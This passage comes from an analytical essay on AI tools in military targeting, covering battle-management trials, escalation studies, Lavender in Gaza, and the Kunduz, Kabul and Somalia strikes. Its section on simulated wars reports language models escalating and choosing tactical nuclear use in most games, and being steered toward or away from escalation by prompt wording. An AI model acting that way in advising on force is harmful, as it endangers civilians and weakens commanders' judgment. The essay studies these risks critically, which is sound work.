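The official account of the second trial, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, is more positive than that of Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the series (and has no connection with Anthropic's model). He told reporters that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a plan that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans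 can* (2025) notes that subtle errors like this take more expertise to catch than blatant ones. Henley's account and the general's can both be true, since people under pressure also produce plans that don't work.

Such errors take longer to find when there are many options to check. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Henley mentions one tool whose recommendations were 70% valid, and would have been more than 90% valid with a single adjustment. At 70%, about 90 of 300 options would fail, and an officer who spent a minute checking each of the 300 would need five hours for one problem. Software should filter out the invalid options. For example, an ordinary rule could check whether an infrared sensor can see through tonight's cloud and, if it can't, remove the options that rely on it before anyone reads them.

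Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the most impressive figures, which come from DASH 3 and compare the best tool with typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, gives several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately set unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages to read beforehand, and the company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated all the prose for its software. No tool was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute.

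Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, but the simulation did not fully include weather, which staff added by hand as events such as airfield closures. The 97% figure therefore does little to show whether the tools had overcome the kind of failure that General Claude described. It is good evidence that software can quickly assemble workable plans from clean data, but weaker evidence about language models, because the published accounts do not specify which tools used them.

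Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a further trial in 2026 but gives no figures for workable plans. Ohlund said the series was moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer", for which a percentage of correct plans would be much harder to define.

### Choosing between courses of action

A course of action is a complete plan for reaching an objective. Software can reject a plan that would run out of fuel, but two feasible plans may put different things at risk. A single score can hide that difference, as it can in a target ranking.

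COA-GPT, an experimental system at the US Army Research Laboratory, uses a language model to draft courses of action and then simulates them. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025), a plan gains 10 points for destroying an enemy unit or seizing key terrain and loses 10 for a friendly unit lost or forced to retreat. The system also counts each side's losses. A plan that destroys six enemy units and loses two friendly ones would score 40, while one that seizes a bridge behind the enemy without a fight would score only 10, even if taking the bridge would cut off the enemy's fuel and end the battle. Gallitelli compares this scoring with the Pentagon's use of body counts to measure progress in Vietnam, and notes that the score omits collateral damage and the will of the population.

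Officers seem to turn to language models where they know least. Chapa and Cantu (2025) found in *Human-Machine Planning* that students at the Marine Corps' staff college used a language model mostly in the early, exploratory part of planning and outside their own specialities. One artillery officer was much keener to use it when assigned to plan supplies than when planning artillery. This is a sensible way to learn the basics of an unfamiliar field, but someone new to the field is badly placed to notice a mistake.

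### Escalation in simulated wars

Some choices between courses of action could widen a war. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five tended to escalate, with rare, sudden nuclear attacks. Those models are long obsolete, but Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer ones in 2025, and stronger reasoning did not prevent it, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

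Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. On each turn, both sides secretly chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but two of those cases came from a random "accident" built into the game, which replaced GPT-5.2's choice with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing.

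GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

The most recent large study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much more restraint. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on single multiple-choice questions and collected about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, though they chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

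Part of the gap comes from counting nuclear use per game instead of per answer. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and an independent 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would lead to it in about 28% of games. GPT-5.2's 64% is still far higher, probably because an opponent who strikes back creates pressure that a single question doesn't. Neither study had a human comparison group, and both concern leaders' decisions in nuclear crises, which differ greatly from choosing how to bomb a depot.

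Another result from Jensen and colleagues applies more directly to planning staffs. They asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A planner who asks only once has no sign that the next answer might differ.

### How a short menu narrows a decision

Suppose staff bring the commander three plans for attacking the depot: bombs from two aircraft, cruise missiles, or drones aimed at the pump house. All three are lawful and would work, so the commander compares cost and risk and picks one. But nobody has weighed the alternatives to attacking the depot, such as blocking the road, jamming the enemy's radios, or waiting two days to see whether the brigades move. A longer list of plans may not help. The software in DASH 2 offered hundreds of options per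 problem, but its task was to choose a weapon for a target that someone had already picked.

Jensen and colleagues measured what a fixed list of options leaves out by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 19% of answers to crisis questions and 39% of other answers. On arms control, where the list offered only cooperation or refusal, all 14 answers that rejected both proposed cooperating with conditions. At least one of two reviewers matched 28 of the 40 alternatives that models proposed to the model's usual choice. So the lists mainly left out conditions, which matter in targeting too, because "strike tonight" and "strike tonight if the yard is empty" are different orders.

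Staff can ask a model for a dissenting option or a critique, but the wording of the request affects the advice they get. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the 2024 war game with one small model. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation lowered the average escalation score by 8%. Telling it to think about balancing its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions lowered the score by 28%, and telling it to think about de-escalation lowered the score by 57%. The scores did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a lower score did not necessarily mean better play. The experiment shows that an instruction can easily steer a model's advice, so staff who want an aggressive plan could presumably steer it toward escalation.

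A critique also tends to stay within the plan it criticises. A model asked what is wrong with the missile option may list air defences and cost without mentioning the road. It is better to ask for a plan that uses different means, a plan without a strike, and the facts that would make each one the best choice. A model will produce objections to a good plan as readily as to a bad one, so their number means little, and someone has to check whether any of them is true. None of these studies tested whether a model's criticism changes a commander's decision.

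When planners consult a model may matter more than how they prompt it. Wilcox and Metcalf, who describe how a model's flawed first plan held back the War College team, advise planners to think about a problem before putting it to a model. Chapa and Cantu suggest set points at which a team compares its own analysis with the model's. People do not always follow the model's first suggestion, though. In the exercise on a Chinese cyber attack, the students settled on a far less aggressive policy than the model had first recommended.

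At a training exercise described by the Modern War Institute, officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division talked a plan through, and within thirty minutes an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the correct format. The officers could compare the draft with what they had just decided. If they had discussed and rejected blocking a road, the transcript would contain their reasons, and the tool could list that option for the commander beside the plan they chose.

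## Approving the strike and carrying it out

After choosing a plan for the depot, the commander still has to authorise it. A crew carries it out hours later, working from different information.

### What the signature covers

For the depot, the commander approves three aimpoints (the pump house and the two southern tanks), a type of bomb and a time of night. The short file behind that decision holds a picture, a paragraph on what the compound is, the lawyer's advice and an estimate of two civilian casualties. The approval also depends on assumptions that nobody can check from the commander's desk, such as that the compound still stores fuel and that the clinic is nearly empty after dark.

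On a planned strike, the crew's positive identification mostly means confirming that the building in their sights is the one in the order and that nothing they can see contradicts the approval. They don't repeat the intelligence work, and usually they couldn't.

The law treats approving a strike and continuing with it as separate decisions. Additional Protocol I requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack, even an approved one, if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Forces can meet this duty only if someone notices the problem, understands why it matters and reaches the people with the weapon.

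Suppose the crew sees lights in the clinic and nine cars outside. They are unlikely to see why the cars matter unless they know that the commander's estimate assumed a nearly empty building. An approval file should therefore include instructions for stopping if its main assumptions appear wrong, such as "Suspend the attack if people are entering or leaving the clinic." A language model could draft these instructions from the facts in the brief on which the approval depends. The commander would then correct them and send them to the crew with the order.

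### Weeks for a depot, minutes for a convoy

The commander approves the strike on the depot after weeks of work by analysts, a validating board and a lawyer. If the commander asks who uses the northern building, someone can find out by morning, and a day's delay does little harm.

If the tanker convoy will reach a tunnel in 25 minutes, an officer with delegated authority decides from live video and a few spoken sentences. Every question gives the convoy more time to escape. The same few people may identify the trucks, estimate the civilian harm and recommend the strike in a single conversation.

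The person approving a strike on a convoy does have one advantage, since staff are watching the target in real time. With a fixed site, the greater danger is that records are out of date, while with a moving target it is that staff in a hurry misread what people on the ground are doing.

### Twenty seconds for a name

The Israeli military reportedly used a targeting tool called Lavender in Gaza to prepare a target list in bulk, and spent less time on each target than the convoy would get. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the software gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be an active militant. It learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for similar characteristics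 in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200 gives examples of characteristics that a system of this type could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. The reporting does not describe Lavender as a language model.

The officers said Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. The total depended on the minimum score the army set. A senior officer called B. said that on days with too few targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times, a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers.

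About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of them. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. If 10% of the 37,000 were wrong, that is 3,700 people, but if the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone would allow anything from about 2,400 to 5,000. The 90% also applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample, and a lower threshold would normally let in a larger share of mistakes. Another source said the training data had included civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct results.

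The officers said the only remaining identity check for alleged junior militants was confirming that the person was male, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and said it does not take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. At that speed, twenty people could review all 37,000 names in one 12-hour shift. At two hours a name, they would need about ten months of daily shifts, so a staff that size could have checked properly only if the army attacked far fewer people.

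The check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but according to B., most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and a man's voice would pass. The officers had almost no time, no obligation to look at other evidence, and an instruction to treat Lavender's result much like an order, so their approval met few of the conditions of real review. B. called his role "a stamp of approval". Adding a model's paragraph of reasons under each name would have made the file look more thorough, but the officer still would not have known who was holding the phone.

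Even if every target had been identified correctly, the strikes would still have killed many civilians. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. They also said that it preferred to strike militants at home, usually at night, and that tracking software called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a target entered his home. Correctly identifying a militant did not protect the relatives at home with him. People set this policy before anyone reviewed individual targets, and it governed thousands of approvals.

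Israel's military denies most of this. The IDF told The Guardian that the system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. The IDF said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. Its rules require analysts to verify each target independently, and it said commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

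The most damaging details come from unnamed officers, whose accounts Fortune (2024) said it could not verify. The Guardian's report adds little independent support because its quotations, as relayed in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, match those in Abraham's article and so come from the same people.

The existence of a scoring tool is well supported, because one piece of evidence for it does not depend on the unnamed officers. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, introduced as "Col. Yoav", described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said the army had used it in May 2021. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the army does not use AI to predict who is a militant, though he also insisted that people make the final decisions. The figures of 37,000,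 90% and 20 seconds all depend on the unnamed officers, four of whom gave the first. The rest of the dispute may arise partly because officers under pressure can skip an independent check that the rules require. As with Habsora, the military has not published how long analysts spend on each file.

### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130U gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The crew was supporting US special forces and their Afghan partners, and meant to hit a Taliban-controlled building about 400 metres away. In a release on the military's investigation, US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2016) attributed the attack to human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures. Nobody in the aircraft or on the ground team knew that the building under fire was a hospital.

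The first mistake was about location. General John Campbell, then commander of US forces in Afghanistan, told reporters that the coordinates had led the crew to an open field and that the crew had settled on a large building nearby. According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the hospital "generally matched" the physical description of the intended target. After an exchange involving the ground commander and the controller directing the aircraft, the crew aimed its weapons at the hospital again.

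If a language model had been turning the radio traffic into a running log, it might well have written, "Crew has located the target building." That sentence would have reinforced the mistake, because anyone reading it would have thought the location was settled. Ordinary software could have done better by comparing the coordinates of the intended target with the point where the guns were aimed, since detecting a 400-metre gap requires no interpretation.

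The second failure was that the crew did not have ready access to the no-strike database during the attack. MSF had given US officials the hospital's correct coordinates, and staff had entered them properly. A fluent summary of the approved target might have reassured the crew, since it could have described the intended building accurately while they were aiming at the hospital. They needed the hospital marked on their display. Campbell's command later had the no-strike data loaded onto aircraft before take-off.

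A language model might have saved lives in the third failure. The crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. From about 2:19, MSF staff told several US officials that the hospital was under attack, but it was unclear at first who was firing. Messages passed through several levels of command before the special forces commander on the ground realised what was happening and stopped the attack at about 2:38, about 19 minutes after the first warning.

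These warnings were in ordinary language and reached different offices, none of which had all the information. A model with access to the messages, the no-strike list and the aircraft's position might have matched the hospital's name to its entry on the list, found an aircraft firing at that location and alerted both the crew and the ground commander within a minute or two. It would also have needed a direct line to someone who could order a halt. A model that only summarised the calls for headquarters could have added another step to the relay. Doctors Without Borders says the strike killed 42 people, including 14 of its staff.

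### The white Corolla in Kabul

The drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021 followed eight hours of surveillance. Three days earlier, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 US service members and more than a hundred civilians in an attack at the airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command (CENTCOM), gave a timeline of the strike at a press briefing, transcribed in CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021).

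In the 36 hours before the strike, US leaders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of which conflicted with what drones were observing. The reports repeatedly said that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. A model asked to summarise them would probably have mentioned the Corolla in its first line and might have left out the conflicts. A more useful summary would have noted that the description did little to narrow the search, because the city was full of white Corollas.

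At 8:52 a.m., a white Corolla stopped at a compound that intelligence had linked to ISIS-K, and a man in the compound handed over a bag. Drones followed the car from then on. McKenzie maintained that the compound was connected to ISIS-K, and said that rockets were fired from there at the airport within about a day. Lt. Gen. Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who later investigated the strike, was less sure. He told reporters, as quoted by Janes, that the failure was probably in linking sound intelligence to "a specific house" and car. On either account, the driver had nothing to do with the plot.

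At 9:35 the car reached another compound, where Nutrition and Education International, an aid group, had an office. The strike came more than seven hours later. A model searching maps, directories and the group's own publications might have found the office in minutes, if its address was listed. This was the best opportunity for a model to help, because finding the office would have given the strike team a fact from outside the video.

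In the afternoon, the team watched men load the car with what it took to be explosives. Truthout, citing military documents obtained by The New York Times, reports that analysts mistook a package for explosives. A running summary could have made this error worse by listing "explosives loaded at compound three" without noting that someone had only inferred this from the shape of a package.

According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), the inspector general found that the civilian deaths resulted from execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes the same bias as a recurring error among strike planners in The New York Times's investigation of more than 100 sites.

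A hypothetical example shows how the bias works. Suppose that, after the first stop, there was a 5% chance that the driver was an attacker (odds of about 1 to 20). The team then sees five more things, such as bags changing hands and passengers getting in and out. If an attacker is one and a half times as likely as an aid worker to do each, the five observations multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and raise the chance to 28%. If the team treats each as three times as likely from an attacker, it multiplies the odds by 243 and puts the chance at 92%. Slightly misjudging each observation can therefore make a weak suspicion feel like reasonable certainty.

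At 4:51 p.m. the Corolla pulled into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and the missile hit at 4:53. CBS News reported that a child had been visible on the video two minutes before launch and that nobody noticed at the time. Seven of the dead were children. A text summary could hardly have helped so close to launch. Vision software that drew a box around a small figure might have helped if someone who could hold fire at once had seen it.

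McKenzie said that this "was not a rushed strike", but also that his forces had no time to study the normal pattern of life around the car. Both statements can be true, because even eight hours of watching a car is too short to learn that its driver makes similar trips every week. According to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), Said told reporters that his team had reviewed the same data as the strike team, so the investigators' main advantages were probably more time and a different question in mind.

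### Whether faster tools leave more time to think

Commanders defend AI in targeting mainly by pointing to its speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, in a post quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, said that advanced tools can do in seconds what used to take hours and sometimes days. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence similarly writes in *What is the kill chain* that AI's main contribution is to shorten every stage without replacing any.

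Speed can save lives. Soldiers under rocket fire need the launcher destroyed before it fires again, and a real car bomb headed for Kabul airport could have killed scores of people. Kunduz shows that speed can also protect civilians when it helps forces stop an attack.

Faster paperwork gives the approving officer more time for hard cases only if the unit uses the saved time that way. If a convoy is 25 minutes from a tunnel and staff spend 15 minutes gathering information, the officer has 10 left to decide. A tool that cuts the gathering to 5 minutes could give the officer 20. But the unit could also keep the officer's time at 10 minutes and attack ten minutes earlier, or spend the saved time on another convoy.

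Reports of how Lavender was used are a reason not to expect that choice. Its users described constant pressure to find more targets, and one source reported adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on personal initiative because attacks had slowed. Another, who defended the system, thought officers' time should be used only to verify senior commanders. Even the time the army set aside for checking went to the most valuable targets, even though junior suspects could be harder to identify. B. gave a better defence when he said he trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". That is a fair reason to consult a score, but it doesn't justify skipping the check on whose phone it is. Before the Minab strike, commanders also reportedly bypassed warnings about old data to save time.

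Figures from Somalia are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars of the two years before and after Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017. Alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have caused about 60 civilian deaths, so the larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase. The US government had also loosened its rules for attacks in part of Somalia shortly before, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Maven's effect can't be isolated from these figures, but nothing in them suggests that staff used any time Maven saved to protect civilians.

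Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A command that disagrees could support its case by logging and publishing how many minutes approving officers spend on easy and doubtful files before and after a tool is introduced, how often they ask for new information, and how many strikes they refuse or suspend. If the tool frees time for judgment, the minutes per doubtful file should rise. No military has published such figures for the systems discussed here.

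### Dividing the work between the commander and the model

The commander, who has the legal duty to judge the expected civilian harm, should decide whether to approve the strike. A model that recommends approval based on the same summary the commander reads adds little to that judgment. Commanders can also give up this judgment without AI by approving strikes by category, as Abraham's sources describe, because nobody then asks whether a particular attack is worth the deaths it is likely to cause.

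A model can reasonably draft the approval file, provided the draft separates observations from inferences. The Kabul file should have read "Men loaded several containers; contents unknown", with the time and a link to the video. The model should also write an innocent explanation and list the facts that would distinguish it from the hostile one. It can invent an innocent explanation for a real attacker as easily as for an aid worker, so the explanation is not evidence by itself. It is useful for finding questions that someone can answer before the strike, such as who occupies the second compound.

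Last-minute alerts offer the most benefit for the least loss of human judgment. Ordinary software should compare aimpoints with approved coordinates and no-strike entries, and vision software should detect people in the imagery. A language model is useful when people send a warning in words, as MSF's staff did. Each alert has to go directly to someone who can hold fire, because two minutes is too short for a message to go up the chain of command.

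An alert can also start an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's vision software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home from work, but the US military rejected the claim. The software had not established who was in the vehicle. Staff can act on an alert to stop a strike with little further checking, but when an alert points to a new target, they should return to identification.

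## Assessing the damage and investigating mistakes

After the strike on the depot, officers again have time to check a language model's output before anyone relies on it. Damage assessment can take weeks, and an investigation into civilian deaths can take months.

### Three stages of damage assessment

Analysts start with physical damage. They use the crew's report, the aircraft's video and the first new images to establish what the weapons hit and broke, which at the depot was the pump house and one of the two tanks. Next they assess function, in this case whether the depot can still deliver fuel. The portable pumps that the enemy brings in matter at this stage, although they don't change the physical damage. Last, analysts assess the whole system, including whether the forward brigades are running short of fuel. The Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026) gives officers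 five days of training in the Joint Chiefs' method for this work.

A language model can help most in the last stage, because much of the evidence is text. It could collect every intercepted complaint about rationing and every report of parked vehicles, with dates and sources, and list them alongside the count of fuel trucks.

A disastrous strike can still look successful in the first two stages of assessment. At Minab, the missiles hit and wrecked the building at the coordinates planners had set. Someone also has to check whether the building was what the target file described.

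### Reports of civilian harm

Damage assessment starts from the target, while a civilian harm assessment starts from a claim that an attack killed or hurt someone. The claim may come from the unit that carried out the attack, a relative, an aid group or a journalist. Staff check whether their forces struck the place at the time claimed, then whether the attack more likely than not harmed civilians. If they accept the claim, the military may acknowledge the harm, offer condolences or investigate further.

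This process can lead a military to admit that it killed many civilians. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Pentagon report, required by Congress, that acknowledges these deaths from two strikes in Yemen in 2025.

A damage assessment can stay wrong for a long time. On 1 April 2018, US forces struck a vehicle near El Buur in Somalia. US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, the command admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead (The Intercept, 2019). Its spokesman called this the command's first confirmed case of civilian casualties in Somalia.

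### Matching a death to a strike

Suppose that five days after the attack on the depot, a woman writes online in dialect that her brother died "by the old cement works, the night the lights went out". The military's strike log contains coordinates, a weapon type and a time of 22:30 Greenwich time on Monday. Local clocks are three hours ahead, so for her the strike happened at 1:30 on Tuesday morning.

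A model can translate the post, look for the place that local people call the cement works, find reports of a power cut and convert the times. It might return the depot strike and one other as possible matches, with reasons for each. An officer can open both log entries and compare them with the woman's own words.

The model can also look for contradictions. If the aid group reports one death and a neighbour reports three, comparing names may show that the neighbour counted two injured men as dead. The comparison may also leave the disagreement unexplained. Frightened people misjudge times and numbers, so a contradiction is a poor reason to reject a witness, but the investigator can ask about it.

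A search that requires exact agreement will reject many true reports. Suppose a true report has an 80% chance (an invented figure) of matching the log on each of three details: date, place name and type of target. If a tool requires all three to match and the mismatches are independent, it will accept only 0.8³, or about 51%, of true reports. The woman's post would fail to match on at least two details, because she gives no date and never uses the word "depot".

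The log may be incomplete. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a Guardian investigation into a covert drone campaign that the United States is waging with the United Arab Emirates in Puntland, in northern Somalia. Staff who search a log that leaves out covert strikes will find no match for a true report about one.

Wrongly rejecting a report can close a family's case for good, whereas a false match takes up perhaps an hour of an investigator's time. A model should therefore rank possible matches but never dismiss a report. An officer who dismisses one should record which logs, spellings and dates the search covered, so that someone can reopen the case when a better translation becomes available.

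### Tracing the decision, and the tool that helped to make it

An investigator also needs to know which records led to each decision. If the targeting platform logged every document that staff opened and every summary that a model wrote, a language model could turn those logs into a readable timeline that links each step to its record. Without the logs, any timeline it wrote would be guesswork, even if it seemed plausible.

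The Pentagon does not seem to have such a record for one well-documented death. In February 2024, a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, during the raids that a Central Command official said computer vision had supported. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the military accepted his death as unintentional and sent his family a letter of condolence. A Central Command spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the AI-supported strikes.

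The second answer undermines the first, since a command that keeps no record of AI use will find no indication of it. Airwars, which has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments, says none of them examined the technology used to select the target. In 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said the agency had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products, which is a partial remedy. If that label stayed attached to each fact as it moved into a target folder, investigators could at least see which facts came from AI.

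Another problem is that a tool that helped plan a strike can repeat the planners' mistakes when it assesses the damage. Suppose staff had never noticed the clinic beside the depot. A model that writes the damage assessment from the folder used to plan the strike would probably describe the clinic's broken windows as "light damage to the northern warehouse". Another company's model would not help if it read the same folder. It would be better for the assessor to see the new images and witness accounts first, write down what she thinks the building is, and only then open the folder.

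An uncorrected mistake can make a targeting tool look accurate. For a year, the official record of the El Buur strike listed five dead militants. Anyone using that record to calculate the accuracy of US targeting would have counted the strike as a complete success, and a model trained on it would have learned from a false example.

### The stalled review after Minab

Within a week of the strike on the school, analysts had finished the physical and functional stages of the damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. Cohen reported for CNN that, as of early July, commanders had still not ordered the third stage. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) almost always carry out that stage, reviewing all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said the lack of a third stage was unprecedented for a strike of this importance.

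A general from outside Central Command led a separate investigation and submitted his findings in April, but Central Command withheld them. According to the sources, it also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still ordering strikes could have used that information to avoid mistakes.

A Defense Department official told CNN only that "the investigation is ongoing". A US official gave a fuller defence, saying that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time because the case needed a body with no ties to Central Command or any agency involved in the strike. The official said the later delay came from the need to examine failures that went back years and involved many layers.

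The argument about independence has some merit, because the DIA maintained the record that labelled the school as military and would have been assessing its own error. But that is a reason to have someone else judge fault, and the third stage doesn't involve judging fault. One of Cohen's sources said that both reviews could have run at once and that the investigators could have used the DIA's work as evidence. The official's account also doesn't explain why so few commanders could see the lessons from the interviews.

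One of CNN's sources suspected another reason nobody ordered the review, which was that senior leaders at the Pentagon and Central Command did not want a repeat of 2025. That year, a third-stage DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The assessment angered the White House and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and the agency's director later lost his job. The source's account is weak evidence of why nobody ordered the review, because only this one anonymous person made the claim.

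Members of Congress have tried to force the Pentagon to release its investigation. In June, senators moved to withhold Hegseth's travel money until it did so, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported a further demand on 13 July. According to Crust News, the report that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold until after the November elections had been nearly finished for months by mid-October. These later accounts concern the investigation and do not indicate that anyone has ordered the third-stage review.

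Trump told Fox News that he doubted "there can be a conclusive report". He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the school could be "AI generated". Investigators can answer such a claim only if they keep the original files and a record of who took each picture and when.

### The strike at Barisha

The attack that followed Maven's alert during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi took place in the Syrian village of Barisha, about 300 metres from the compound US special forces were raiding. According to Shabibi, most American surveillance was focused on the compound, which may explain why human observers missed the vehicle. Barakat, who survived, said his two friends had been driving him home from the olive press where they all worked.

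The military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation, but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book, so for more than six years Barakat could not have asked whether a software alert had led to the strike.

People had not seen the vehicle without the tool, so this case is unusually direct evidence of what the tool changed. The case does not show that the software made an error, because a vehicle near a raid can be a real threat. The public record doesn't show what persuaded the commander that this vehicle was one.

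### Somalia before and after Maven

In the same November 2026 investigation, Shabibi compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's computer vision reached Baledogle airbase there. Bot Mutiny summarises the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
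| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the rise in deaths, and a higher rate per strike would account for the remaining 19 or so. The share of harmful strikes, in the last row, seems to be better evidence of whether individual strikes became more dangerous, because one very deadly attack can't dominate it. But the numbers are so small that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four, even if the true share had not changed.

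Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration also declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and increasingly used private contractors. Any of these changes could increase civilian harm without new software. Harm could also increase if al-Shabaab, the armed group US forces were attacking, changed its behaviour, for instance by moving fighters into towns. The published counts do not record where each target was or how many people lived nearby.

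The counts depend on what researchers include. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a page from its 2025 archive, gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. The November analysis reaches 104 in four of those years, probably because it also includes strikes with weaker evidence of American responsibility. An article carried by Hiiraan Online explains that narrow criteria would miss covert US strikes, which the United States has at times passed off as someone else's, while broad criteria may blame it for attacks by others. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the data from before 2019, so the change of record-keeper falls in the middle of the "after" period. A more thorough search for local reports after the change would look like a rise in harm.

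A longer comparison points in the opposite direction. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports Airwars figures that combine strikes and ground operations. Under Bush and Obama there were 67 operations, with at least 59 alleged civilian deaths, or 0.88 per operation. In Trump's first term there were 276, with at least 134 such deaths, or 0.49 per operation. The periods differ in too many other ways to credit Maven with the fall, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on the choice of baseline.

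So the Somalia data cannot separate Maven's effect from the effects of the rules, the enemy or how harm was counted. Shabibi acknowledges this, calling firm conclusions about AI's role "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. His narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, is sound.

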